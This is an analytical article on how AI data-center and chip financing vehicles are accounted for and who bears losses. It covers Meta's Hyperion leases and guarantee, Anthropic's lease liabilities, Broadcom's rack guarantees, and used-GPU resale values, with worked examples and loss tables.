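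Suppose a tenant has a four-year lease with four options to renew, none of which passes that test. The tenant first reports a liability of $8.9 billion, which falls to $2.4 billion after three years. Each renewal at the last moment raises the liability back to $8.9 billion, so a tenant that used all four options this way would occupy the building for 20 years and pay $50 billion without ever reporting a liability above $8.9 billion. If it had to give a year's notice of each renewal, the peak would be about $10.8 billion. A tenant that signed for the full 20 years would report $31.2 billion on the first day.

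Meta's committed rent at Hyperion is somewhat higher, at about $3.1 billion a year. Discounted at the same 5%, the first four years of rent would produce a liability of about $10.9 billion. Counting all 20 years at a flat rent would raise it to about $38 billion.

Neither figure is on Meta's balance sheet yet. A tenant records the liability only when it can use the property, which at Hyperion should happen in 2029. Until then, Meta discloses the commitment in the notes that explain its accounts. The usual reason for waiting is that a tenant owes nothing if the landlord never delivers. That reason is weaker at Hyperion, because Meta must pay full rent from the agreed date even if the buildings are late.

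Meta describes the Hyperion contracts as operating leases. An operating lease puts a liability on the balance sheet, but companies usually leave it out of the debt they report. A finance lease, under which the tenant takes on most of the asset's value, looks much more like a loan.

### Why Anthropic's leases will reach its balance sheet

Short leases keep most of Hyperion's possible rent out of Meta's accounts. Anthropic's leases on the Broadcom racks run for five years, which may be most of a chip's useful life, so a renewal option would leave little rent out of Anthropic's accounts.

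Anthropic's rent must total about $8.2 billion a year for the June vehicle to repay all its notes. Discounted at the notes' average interest rate of roughly 6%, five years of that rent is worth about $34.5 billion, which equals the vehicle's entire debt because a loan is worth the present value of the payments that clear it. Once all the racks are in service, Anthropic should therefore have recorded lease liabilities nearly as large as the borrowing that people describe as off its balance sheet. The total will be somewhat lower if Anthropic has already paid down the earliest leases.

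The liability also depends on the interest rate used to discount the rent. A tenant that cannot work out the rate built into its rent uses the rate at which it could borrow against similar collateral. A weaker borrower faces a higher rate, so it can report a smaller liability for the same rent. At 9%, the same rent would produce a liability of only $31.9 billion.

Most of Anthropic's leases are not yet on its balance sheet because they have not begun. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that leases Anthropic had signed but not begun rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion on 30 June 2026. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment.

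For Anthropic, "off-balance-sheet" mostly describes the period between signing a lease and the lease beginning. That delay can still make a big difference to the accounts of a company growing this fast. If Anthropic signs new leases faster than earlier ones begin, most of its commitments could stay in the notes for years, even though it eventually records every lease.

Some obligations may never become lease liabilities. Global Data Center Hub describes 20-year power and data center arrangements under which Anthropic bears fuel costs without a cap. If these contracts count as leases, the liability generally excludes payments that vary with usage or cost, so Anthropic would record fuel costs only as it used the fuel.

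Contracts for computing as a service mostly stay off the balance sheet too. If a cloud company decides which machines to use and can swap them, the customer is buying a service and has no leased asset to record. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic is now leasing more chips directly and placing them in dedicated facilities. Leasing chips from a vehicle will therefore put more on Anthropic's balance sheet than buying the same computing from a cloud company would.

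### What a guarantor has to record

A company that guarantees someone else's debt generally records a liability when it gives the guarantee, even if it never expects to pay. The amount is the guarantee's fair value, roughly what an unrelated company would charge for making the same promise.

The June notes allow a rough estimate of the value of Broadcom's guarantee. If the 2.75-point interest-rate gap between the A2 and B notes were the price of the guarantee, and the vehicle repaid $30 billion of senior notes evenly over five years, the guarantee would be worth a little over $2 billion in present value. The $29 billion maximum appears only in the footnotes to Broadcom's accounts. Recording all of it would have added almost a third to the $91.5 billion of total liabilities Broadcom reported on 3 May.

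The maximum is more than Broadcom is likely to lose. As Cape Fear Advisors explains, a guarantor has to disclose the most it could pay before subtracting anything it might recover, for example by selling the racks.

Under the traditional rule, a company records a loss after the first day when a payment becomes "probable" (likely to happen) and the company can estimate the amount. The standard gives no percentage, but accountants often look for a chance of about 70% or more. A company with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $10 billion would therefore record no loss.

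Since 2020, large listed companies have had to use a stricter rule for guarantees of another company's credit. They record the loss they expect on average, which in this example is 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion. Broadcom's June promise to cover Anthropic's rent looks like such a guarantee. The October promise is harder to classify because Broadcom calls it residual value support and the payment depends on the price of the racks as well as on a default.

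Broadcom's balance sheet for 3 May includes nothing for either guarantee. The company signed the June guarantee five weeks after that date and described it in a note on later events. Its accounts for the year ended 1 November 2026 should be the first audited ones to cover both guarantees.

Meta does not have to put an opening value on its guarantee in the same way, because a tenant's guarantee of the property it rents comes under the lease standard. That standard counts only the amount the tenant will probably have to pay. Meta considers a payment improbable, so it has recorded nothing.

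Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, made the lease accounting a "critical audit matter", according to *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* (2026), a post by a commercial property professional. US auditors use that term for an important item that required especially difficult judgment. Its use here confirms that the accounting result depends heavily on judgment, but does not mean that Ernst & Young objected. According to the post, Meta and Ernst & Young agreed that a payment was unlikely.

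### The charge of arbitrage

Van Nieuwerburgh calls Meta's treatment "a form of regulatory arbitrage", meaning that Meta gets more favorable accounting by changing the form of a commitment while keeping most of its substance. Meta records neither the rent for later lease terms nor the guarantee, although in his view one of the two is certain to become a liability, the rent if Meta stays or the guarantee if it leaves.

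"Certain" goes too far, because Meta could also leave when the buildings are worth more than their thresholds, and then it would owe nothing. But the argument survives in a weaker form. Suppose that Meta faces these odds at the first renewal date:

| Outcome | Chance | What Meta owes |
|---|---|---|
| Renews | 60% | Four more years' rent |
| Leaves, and the campus is worth less than the threshold | 20% | A guarantee payment |
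| Leaves, and the campus is worth more | 20% | Nothing |

Meta records no liability for renewal or for the guarantee, because renewal is not reasonably certain and a guarantee payment is not probable. Yet there is an 80% chance that it will owe one or the other. The accounting rules have a separate test for each liability, and neither test covers the combined chance.

The two liabilities are also linked, because if the campus loses value, leaving becomes more expensive and Meta has more reason to renew. A large enough guarantee payment could make renewal reasonably certain, since the cost of leaving is one factor a tenant has to consider. Meta's accounting is therefore easiest to defend if it expects the campus to hold its value.

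### The reply that the commitments are disclosed and avoidable

In Meta's defense, it has not promised to rent the campus for 20 years. If it recorded 20 years of rent and then left in 2033, its accounts would have shown debt it never owed. Meta also discloses the guarantee, the committed rent and its maximum loss in its filings, so investors can add them to its debt if they want to.

The unrecorded debt is also small relative to Meta's size. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Meta's leverage at the end of 2025 at 25% using the book value of its equity and 4% using the market value. Adding Beignet's bonds would still leave the market-value figure below 10%. But this argument is stronger for Hyperion alone than for the practice in general, which Meta has already repeated in El Paso and other companies may copy.

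Cape Fear Advisors argues that every company involved in the June vehicle disclosed what the rules require, but it also found that readers had to piece the deal together from several companies' filings. In April, Broadcom named Anthropic as the user of the computing capacity, but when it described the financing in June, it mentioned only "a customer".

Companies only have to report what matters to their own investors, so those with the largest exposures may disclose the least about them. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and can include that stake in a larger total. Destiny Tech100, a small investment fund, had to name Anthropic because a $100 million stake was important to the fund.

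Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors asked whether companies could follow every rule and still keep the financing off "Anthropic's own page". The prospectus partly answers this, since it discloses $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun. But Anthropic left its total committed spending blank in the October version, and Global Data Center Hub warns that readers cannot get the total by adding up the separate figures, because they overlap.

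### Moody's count, and what better disclosure would add

Van Nieuwerburgh cites Moody's finding that the largest cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* gives the off-balance-sheet amount as $662 billion for the five largest companies, or 113% of their combined adjusted debt.

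Most of the $660 billion is probably rent on leases that companies have signed but not begun, because under the rules companies report such firm commitments only in the notes. If so, companies will add most of it to their balance sheets as the buildings open, at a lower, discounted value. The total would also exclude renewals that a tenant can decline, such as 16 of Hyperion's 20 years. Moody's makes a related point in the title of its commentary, which says reported lease commitments "May Understate Economic Risk".

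Critics and defenders of these vehicles agree on most of the facts. Meta and Broadcom have disclosed their largest exposures, as defenders say. But comparing companies by their reported debt will mislead investors, because two companies with nearly the same economic commitment can report liabilities of $8.9 billion and $31.2 billion.

Van Nieuwerburgh asks for fuller disclosure of renewal options and residual value guarantees. For Hyperion, a useful table would show the guarantee's threshold at each renewal date next to the debt that Beignet will still owe. Investors could then estimate for themselves what the campus will be worth and calculate what leaving would cost Meta.

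US companies already have to report a major new obligation under an off-balance-sheet arrangement within four business days. Broadcom filed its report on the October vehicle the day after the lenders announced the deal, according to AiSeek. Changing the rules for what goes on the balance sheet takes much longer. SEC staff recommended new lease accounting in 2005, and the current rule took effect in 2019. If a reform that began now took as long, it would take effect in 2040, after Meta had made two of its four renewal decisions at Hyperion.

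## What used AI chips are worth to a lender

Accounting rules determine where a vehicle's debt appears, but how much lenders lose in a default depends more on what the vehicle's assets are worth when the tenant stops paying. In the earlier example, the lenders ended up $17.1 short because two-year-old chips sold for only $40. Both the resale price and the rent from a new tenant depend on how much a used chip can still earn.

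### Accounting life, working life and market price

Disputes about how fast chips age often mix up three different quantities.

A chip's accounting life is the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost. Managers estimate it, auditors review it, and listed companies publish it in their annual reports. An owner that pays $100 for a chip records an expense of $16.67 a year if it chooses six years, or $33.33 if it chooses three. The choice changes reported profit, but not the cash the chip brings in or the price a buyer will pay for it.

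A chip's working life is how long it earns more than it costs to run. Owners often retire chips before they break down, once the rent no longer covers electricity, space and repairs. If power is scarce, an owner may retire a chip that still makes money, because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity. Analysts estimate working life from how long owners keep old chips in service and what customers pay to renew their contracts.

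The market price is what someone would pay for the chip today. Only completed sales measure it directly, and few sellers publish them. IntuitionLabs counts more than two dozen channels for Nvidia's H100 chip, from hourly rental to second-hand sale, with prices that can differ by a factor of eight. A lender therefore cannot learn much from one quoted price.

Lenders can instead estimate the price from rents, because a chip is worth roughly the present value of what it will earn after running costs. Suppose a chip rents for $30 a year, costs $10 a year to run and has three working years left. At a discount rate of 10%,

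value = 20/1.1 + 20/1.1² + 20/1.1³ ≈ $50.

With six years left, the same chip would have been worth $87. It therefore loses more than 40% of its value in three years even if its rent never falls.

### What older chips earned in 2025 and 2026

Far more evidence exists on rents than on sales, and much of it concerns the H100, which first reached customers in late 2022. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that the rent on a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. Most observers had expected rents to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. Some customers renewed at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed contracts lasting until 2028.

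Scarcity explains much of this. Demand from AI agents grew quickly, and a jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their plans. AI labs also renewed contracts on old machines instead of releasing them. Old chips gain value when replacements are expensive or unavailable, but can lose that gain once supply catches up.

H100 rents were still high in October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a transaction rate of $2.74 an hour with a median of $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates. A lender who relied on the advertised rates would overestimate the chip's income by almost 30%.

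*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised rates for 17 chip models across 75 providers, which allows a comparison between chips of different ages. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly rate for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22% a year. Providers still list designs that are at least six years old, though the listed chips may not be rented. The mix of listings also changes from month to month, which can move a median even if no provider changes its price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average meant to limit such jumps.

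Lenders have to recover a fixed number of dollars, so a widening gap between the rents on old and new chips does them little harm if the old chips' rents don't fall. In April 2026, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $1.80 an hour more than the older H200, and the investor Tunguz read the widening gap as a sign of depreciation. But rents on the still older H100 had just risen by almost 40%.

By the end of November the evidence conflicted. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Brokers suggested in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that some AI startups had committed to more capacity than they could use. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour.

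Yet CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a short Chinese market report from 4 December, reports that B200 rents rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour over three months. SpaceX's reduced rent is still above $8.92, so SpaceX may simply have been charging an unusually high price. But a three-month comparison can hide a fall in the last few weeks.

Rents also depend heavily on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts CoreWeave's three-to-six-month contracts at about $40 million a year per megawatt, and other companies' five-year contracts at $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At the top of that range, a five-year contract brings in $93.5 million per megawatt. An owner who could earn $40 million in the first year would need an average of only $13.4 million a year over the next four to match that. Owners and customers therefore seem to expect much lower rents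 later, although owners also accept less in return for certainty. A lender who assumes today's short-term rents will last is likely to overvalue a used chip.

### Whether six years is too long

Large technology companies generally spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years. In January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That same month, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

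Critics think these periods are too long. The investor Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026), Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a US policy institute, suggests that chips may last only about three years, though he says nobody has confirmed the figure. He adds that Nvidia and its rival AMD release new chips every year, which keeps lowering the resale value of older ones.

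The rise in H100 rents is the best argument for assuming that AI chips have a six-year useful life. SemiAnalysis points out that financial analysts were criticizing that assumption only months before rents rose, and that higher rents keep old chips profitable for longer. CFi.CN estimates that a B200 covers its cost in about nine months at current rents, though this seems to ignore the cost of power and buildings. Nvidia claims that its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade.

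Bankers and fund managers doubt that chips can serve as long-term collateral and want stronger guarantees than Nvidia first offered, according to *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times. Nvidia hoped to create a market like the one for leased aircraft, but three bankers said investors were not ready to treat chips that way. A lessor that takes back a common type of airliner can offer it to many airlines and knows from long experience what it should fetch. Nvidia replied that its computing is a "productive, durable and fungible asset" and that lenders assess each deal for themselves.

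So far, the evidence supports a working life of five or six years for the H100, at least while computing is scarce. Three years looks too short, although it may be a fair estimate of how long a chip stays good enough for the most demanding work. But a lender needs to know what the chip would sell for on the day of a default, and a chip could run profitably for six years and still lose most of its resale value in the first two.

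### Five years of debt against two price paths

The table uses the earlier example of a vehicle that bought $100 of chips with $90 of debt at 6%, repaid in five equal annual payments. In this example, the tenant has paid on time so far and selling the chips costs nothing. In the slow case, resale prices fall by 20% a year, close to the fall in advertised rents for the oldest chips Sarı studied. In the fast case, they fall by 40% a year, a deliberately harsh assumption. Figures are in dollars.

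| End of year | Debt remaining | Resale value, slow fall | Surplus or shortfall | Resale value, fast fall | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | +10.0 | 100.0 | +10.0 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 80.0 | +6.0 | 60.0 | −14.0 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 64.0 | +6.9 | 36.0 | −21.1 |
| 3 | 39.2 | 51.2 | +12.0 | 21.6 | −17.6 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 41.0 | +20.8 | 13.0 | −7.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 32.8 | +32.8 | 7.8 | +7.8 |

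In the fast case, a default would cost the lender the most at the end of the second year. The chips are worth more than the debt at every payment date only if prices fall by less than about 24% a year.

The shortfall also depends on the size of the loan. If the vehicle borrowed only $65 on the same terms, matching the share of debt in Valor's $5.4 billion purchase for xAI, the shortfall after two years in the fast case would fall from $21.1 to about $5. If it borrowed $98, close to the share in the June Broadcom vehicle, the chips would be worth slightly less than the debt after one year even in the slow case.

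### Who could use a second-hand TPU

Almost any AI developer can use an Nvidia chip, because most AI software already runs on one. TPUs rely on Google's own software to translate a model's code into instructions for the chip, so a developer that has always used Nvidia's chips would have to adapt its programs and learn new tools before a cheap TPU saved it any money. Lenders also have less price history for TPUs, since SemiAnalysis's rental survey lists only Nvidia and AMD chips.

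Location narrows the market further. Google designed TPUs to work in large linked groups, so a few racks are less useful on their own. A buyer who moved them would need another building with enough power and the right cooling. The racks should therefore sell for more if the buyer can keep running them where they are.

Google is the most natural buyer, because it already has the software, the engineers and cloud customers who rent TPUs. But a buyer with few rivals can offer a low price. If a set of racks were worth $50 to Google and $15 to the next-best buyer, the sale price could be anywhere in between. Broadcom has a reason to push for a higher price, since every extra dollar can reduce what it owes under its guarantee.

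### Buildings with a grid connection

A data center can outlast several generations of chips. Arun puts typical building leases at 10 to 15 years, so a tenant will probably have to replace its chips at least once before the lease ends. According to Epoch AI, a site's value lies largely in its power connection, permits and completed grid work, which competitors cannot quickly reproduce. Even a building with outdated cooling may be worth buying for its electricity supply.

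But a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts suits only a handful of tenants, and a new tenant may have to spend heavily on refitting it. Lenders against buildings have more time to sell than lenders against chips, but they may find just as few buyers. The extra time helps only if demand recovers, because a grid connection is worth much less when nobody needs the power.

### Why tenants tend to default when chips are cheap

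A default won't necessarily happen when chip prices are low. If Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor, the competitor would need more computing and used chips might sell well, although demand for TPUs would rise less if the competitor ran on Nvidia's chips. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Anthropic would struggle to pay its rent just as other companies were offering less for chips. In his Chicago Booth article, Hepp adds that if several large labs defaulted together, many chips could reach the second-hand market at once and push prices down further. He points to two events in July 2026 that could weaken demand for paid AI computing. A Chinese lab released a free model that came close to the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models.

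Resale values also fall by more than rents do. In the earlier example, a chip with three working years left was worth $50 because it earned $30 a year and cost $10 to run. If a slump cuts the rent to $20, the income after running costs halves. If the owner also expects to retire the chip after two years instead of three, its value becomes

10/1.1 + 10/1.1² ≈ $17.

A one-third fall in rent has removed about two-thirds of the chip's value.

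Lenders who ignore the link between tenant defaults and chip prices will underestimate their losses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tenant defaults after two years, and that the slow and fast price falls in the table are equally likely. If defaults were unrelated to chip prices, the expected loss would be 0.10 × 0.5 × 21.1, or about $1.1. If the tenant defaulted only when prices fell fast, the expected loss would double to $2.1, even though the chance of default and the average chip price would be unchanged.

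Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that chip rents and the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, moved in opposite directions in 2026. CFi.CN reports that rents rose while token prices fell, so companies that rent chips need more usage to break even. High rents support the value of the chips that lenders hold as collateral but strain the tenants who pay them. Part of the fall in token prices may be harmless, because more efficient models produce more tokens from each hour of chip time. But if AI companies cannot earn back what they pay for computing, they will eventually rent less, and chip prices would then fall when tenants are already financially weak.

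## Who loses money if the tenant stops paying

When a tenant defaults and its chips sell for less than they cost, the contracts determine who bears the loss and in what order. In the June 2026 Broadcom vehicle, the equity investors lose first and the junior lenders second. Broadcom then pays up to its cap, and the senior lenders bear any remaining loss.

### A default before any debt is repaid

Suppose that Anthropic defaults just after the vehicle has bought every rack, before it has repaid any principal. The vehicle has spent $30 billion of senior debt, $4.5 billion of junior debt and about $0.8 billion of equity, or $35.3 billion in all. Leaving aside missed interest and the cost of a sale, if the racks sell for S billion dollars, then

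Broadcom's payment = min(29, max(0, 30 − S)).

The losses are as follows (in billions of dollars):

| Racks sell for | Equity loses | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

If the racks sell for $32 billion, the senior lenders receive $30 billion and the junior lenders $2 billion. Broadcom starts to pay when the racks sell for less than 85% of their cost. It covers each further dollar of decline until the price falls below $1 billion, when its payments reach their cap. The senior lenders therefore rely almost entirely on Broadcom's ability to pay, and the cap barely affects them.

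The full backstop agreement is not public, so the table is based on short descriptions that do not quite match. Broadcom says its maximum applies to lease obligations, while Quartz describes a duty to cover the senior notes. A claim for unpaid rent would differ from a claim for unpaid senior debt because rent, which would total about $41 billion over five years, includes interest and the junior lenders' share. Like Epoch AI, the table applies the maximum to what the senior lenders are still owed after a sale.

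### How the losses change over time

If Anthropic defaulted partway through the deliveries, the vehicle would presumably stop borrowing, so lenders would keep the money they had promised but not yet lent.

For later defaults, the next table assumes that the vehicle borrows everything at once and repays it in five equal annual payments, at 5.75% on the senior debt and 8.5% on the junior debt. The racks lose 40% of their value each year, the harsher of the two price paths used earlier for chips (in billions of dollars):

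| Default at end of year | Senior debt left | Junior debt left | Racks sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Even on this path, Broadcom pays at most about a fifth of its $29 billion maximum. If the racks lost only 20% of their value a year, Broadcom would pay nothing, and the junior lenders would lose a small amount only if the tenant defaulted in the first year.

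But resale prices may not fall smoothly. Few companies can use second-hand TPUs, and a default by Anthropic could coincide with a collapse in demand for them. If the racks sold for a tenth of their cost after two years, Broadcom would owe more than $15 billion. Cape Fear Advisors points out that none of the filings about the vehicle gives a resale value, so outsiders can see only Broadcom's maximum loss, not its likely one.

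### The October vehicle

Investors without Broadcom's support provided about $19.5 billion of the October vehicle's $63 billion, so they would absorb more losses than in June before Broadcom pays anything.

Under the formula Bloomberg reported, Broadcom makes up the difference if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount. Suppose the lease amount starts at $60 billion and Anthropic defaults before paying any of it down. If the racks sold for $50 billion, the unsupported investors would lose $13 billion and Broadcom would pay nothing. If they sold for $30 billion, those investors would lose all $19.5 billion and Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would owe $43.5 billion and the first-lien lenders would still be repaid in full.

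Broadcom's payments therefore begin when the racks sell for less than 69% of their cost, compared with 85% in June. Later in the lease, the first-lien lenders could lose money even with this support. With $30 billion outstanding on the lease, Broadcom would pay enough to bring the sale proceeds up to $21.75 billion. If the vehicle still owed first-lien lenders $25 billion and the racks sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $11.75 billion and the lenders would lose $3.25 billion.

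Some accounts describe Broadcom's promise more broadly. 杨 writes in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that Broadcom will bear the loss if the assets fall in value. Under the reported formula, Broadcom owes nothing for a fall in value as long as Anthropic keeps paying. If the rent repays all the debt, the racks' final value doesn't affect the lenders either. If the lease left part of the debt to be repaid from a final sale, the lenders could lose money on that sale, and a guarantee that applied only after a default would not cover the loss.

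### Meta's exit from Louisiana

If Meta leaves the Louisiana campus and the buildings are worth less than their thresholds, Meta, as guarantor, pays from the first dollar of the shortfall because there are no junior lenders to absorb losses before it. The owners bear only the loss in value between what the campus cost them and the thresholds, and Meta shares that loss because it owns 20% of the equity.

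In the earlier example of an exit in 2037, Beignet owed $20 billion and the thresholds totaled $21 billion. Even if the campus were worthless, Meta's payment would repay the lenders in full.

The lenders would lose money if the thresholds fell below the debt. If the thresholds were $18 billion, the debt $20 billion and the campus worth $5 billion, Meta would pay $13 billion and the lenders would be $2 billion short. Van Nieuwerburgh's account of how the parties sized the guarantee suggests that they meant to prevent such a shortfall. The larger danger for the lenders is that Meta could not pay.

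### If the guarantor weakens too

Anthropic is the tenant of both Broadcom vehicles, so its bankruptcy could trigger both guarantees. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt two years into the June leases, and the June racks had followed the harsh price path. Suppose also that the October vehicle had just bought all its racks, had repaid nothing and could sell the racks for $30 billion. Broadcom would then owe a total of about $20 billion under the two guarantees.

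Broadcom could probably pay that amount. It had $19.6 billion of cash on 3 May 2026, and it could cut its dividends and share buybacks, on which it spent $14.6 billion in the previous six months. KSL reports that Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies.

These figures come from a boom, though, and an AI slump would cut Broadcom's sales just as lenders were asking it for cash. Broadcom warns that losing any of its five largest end customers could seriously harm its business. It also said in April that Anthropic's use of the new TPU capacity depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

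If Broadcom also went bankrupt, the senior lenders would have an ordinary unsecured claim against it. If the June racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $10 billion. If its unsecured creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the senior lenders would get $4 billion from Broadcom and lose $6 billion, or 20% of what they lent, even though the contract promised to make them whole. They are much more likely to lose money this way than through a shortfall above the cap.

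### If the shortfall exceeds the cap

Missed interest and selling costs would increase the shortfall, but in most cases not by enough to reach the June cap of $29 billion. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders would be short by $10 billion before these costs. Six months of missed interest on the senior debt would add about $0.9 billion, and selling costs of 5% of the price would add $1 billion, bringing the shortfall to $11.9 billion.

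### If a new tenant pays less

The vehicle could lease the racks to someone else instead of selling them. It needs about $8.2 billion a year, of which $7.1 billion goes to the senior lenders. If a new tenant paid $7.5 billion a year, the senior lenders would get everything they were due and the junior lenders would get about a third of their annual payment. If the tenant paid $6 billion, the junior lenders would get nothing and the senior lenders would be short by $1.1 billion a year. Broadcom would presumably have to cover that shortfall, which has a total present value of about $4.5 billion.

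A rent cut of about 14% would wipe out the junior lenders' income, and any deeper cut would cost Broadcom money. Lenders could wait for a better offer, but the racks would age in the meantime.

Broadcom can arrange a sale of the racks, but it and the junior lenders might also disagree about whether to sell. Suppose a buyer offers $30 billion immediately, while a new lease has an even chance of being worth $28 billion or $34 billion. The lease is worth more on average, but Broadcom would prefer the sale because the sale costs it nothing and the lease might cost it $2 billion. The junior lenders would get nothing from the sale and have an even chance of getting $4 billion from the lease. Unless the contract gives them a say, they may lose money that a more patient seller could have recovered.

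In Louisiana, a lower market rent would reduce the value of the buildings and so increase Meta's payment. But Meta pays only once, when it leaves, so the guarantee would not cover the additional loss if the venture kept a building and rents fell further.

### If a bankruptcy court releases the tenant

A tenant reorganizing under US Chapter 11 bankruptcy can reject a lease if the court approves. It then returns the asset and stops paying rent. Rejection counts as a breach of the lease, so the owner can claim its losses, but the owner must share whatever money is available with the tenant's other unsecured creditors.

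If Anthropic rejected the June leases and the racks sold for $20 billion, the lenders and Broadcom would lose a combined $14.5 billion. At 30 cents on the dollar, a claim for that amount would recover about $4.4 billion. A guarantor usually takes over the lenders' claim for the amount it has paid them. If Broadcom and the junior lenders shared the recovery in proportion to their losses, Broadcom would get back $3 billion and the junior lenders about $1.4 billion, though the money could take years to arrive.

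Rejection would not normally release Broadcom, because a guarantor generally remains liable when the company it guaranteed goes bankrupt. This protection is a large part of why the senior lenders accept a lower interest rate.

Anthropic could also threaten to reject the lease to negotiate a lower rent. It would have good reason to do so if similar racks rented for $6 billion a year and its lease cost $8.2 billion. If the vehicle accepted a lower rent, Broadcom might have to make up the difference, depending on the unpublished terms.

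If the court decided that the lease was really a loan, Anthropic might be able to keep the racks and treat only their current value as secured debt. If the racks were worth $20 billion and $34.5 billion was owed, the other $14.5 billion would become an unsecured claim. The reported formulas for Broadcom's payment depend on a sale price, but there would be no sale, so the lenders would want the contract to say what happens in that case.

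Bankruptcy law also limits how much future rent a landlord can claim for a building. The limit is one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, but never more than three years' rent. If Meta went bankrupt at the start of its first Louisiana lease term, the venture could claim about $3.1 billion of future rent instead of $12.3 billion. Meta's lenders might have to argue in court over whether the limit also applied to the guarantee. The limit does not apply to leases of equipment such as chips.

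### How much risk moves to investors

People often say that these vehicles move risk from technology companies to investors. In fact the guarantor keeps much of it. The table shows Broadcom's share of the total loss if Anthropic defaults before any debt is repaid:

| Racks sell for this share of their cost | June vehicle | October vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 70% | 38% |
| 25% | 80% | 59% |
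| 0% | 82% | 69% |

The claim is fairly accurate for modest losses, especially in the October vehicle, but much less accurate for severe ones. Investors without a guarantee absorb losses up to a fixed amount, and Broadcom bears nearly all losses beyond that.

The vehicle reduces Broadcom's risk compared with financing the racks itself and leasing them directly to Anthropic, in which case it would have borne the whole loss. But Broadcom still carries more risk than if it had sold the racks to a customer for cash, because it would then have borne none of the loss.

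Without the vehicle, Meta would have owned the Louisiana campus and carried all the risk of a fall in its value. With it, Meta has passed on all but its 20% share of any loss above the thresholds. If Meta leaves within 16 years, it still bears nearly all of any loss below them. Blue Owl's funds have therefore taken on much less of the risk of a crash than their 80% ownership suggests.

### The $370 billion estimate

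Broadcom may give more guarantees beyond its first two. One bank estimates that Broadcom could eventually support $370 billion of financing and lose about $42 billion in the worst case modelled. The $370 billion is a projection, not a commitment, and is about half of what the platform's full 20 gigawatts would cost at the June vehicle's price per gigawatt. More deals are in preparation. Wallstreetcn reported in October that Broadcom planned to raise $30 billion of debt for OpenAI.

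A loss of $42 billion would be about 11% of the $370 billion, far less than Broadcom could owe under contracts like those it has signed. Broadcom's maximum would be about $300 billion if all the financing had the June vehicle's structure, or about $255 billion if it had the October structure. Broadcom would not owe either sum all at once, but both are so far above $42 billion that the loss must depend heavily on how many tenants default and what their racks sell for.

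Several combinations of tenant defaults and resale prices would cost Broadcom $42 billion. If every tenant defaulted before repaying anything, Broadcom would lose that much if the racks sold for about 74% of their cost under the June structure, or 58% under the October structure. If the racks sold for 40% of their cost, it would lose that much if tenants accounting for about a quarter of the financing defaulted under the June structure, or about two-fifths under the October structure. Broadcom would lose more than the modelled worst case in a slump in which most AI labs failed and there were few buyers for used chips.

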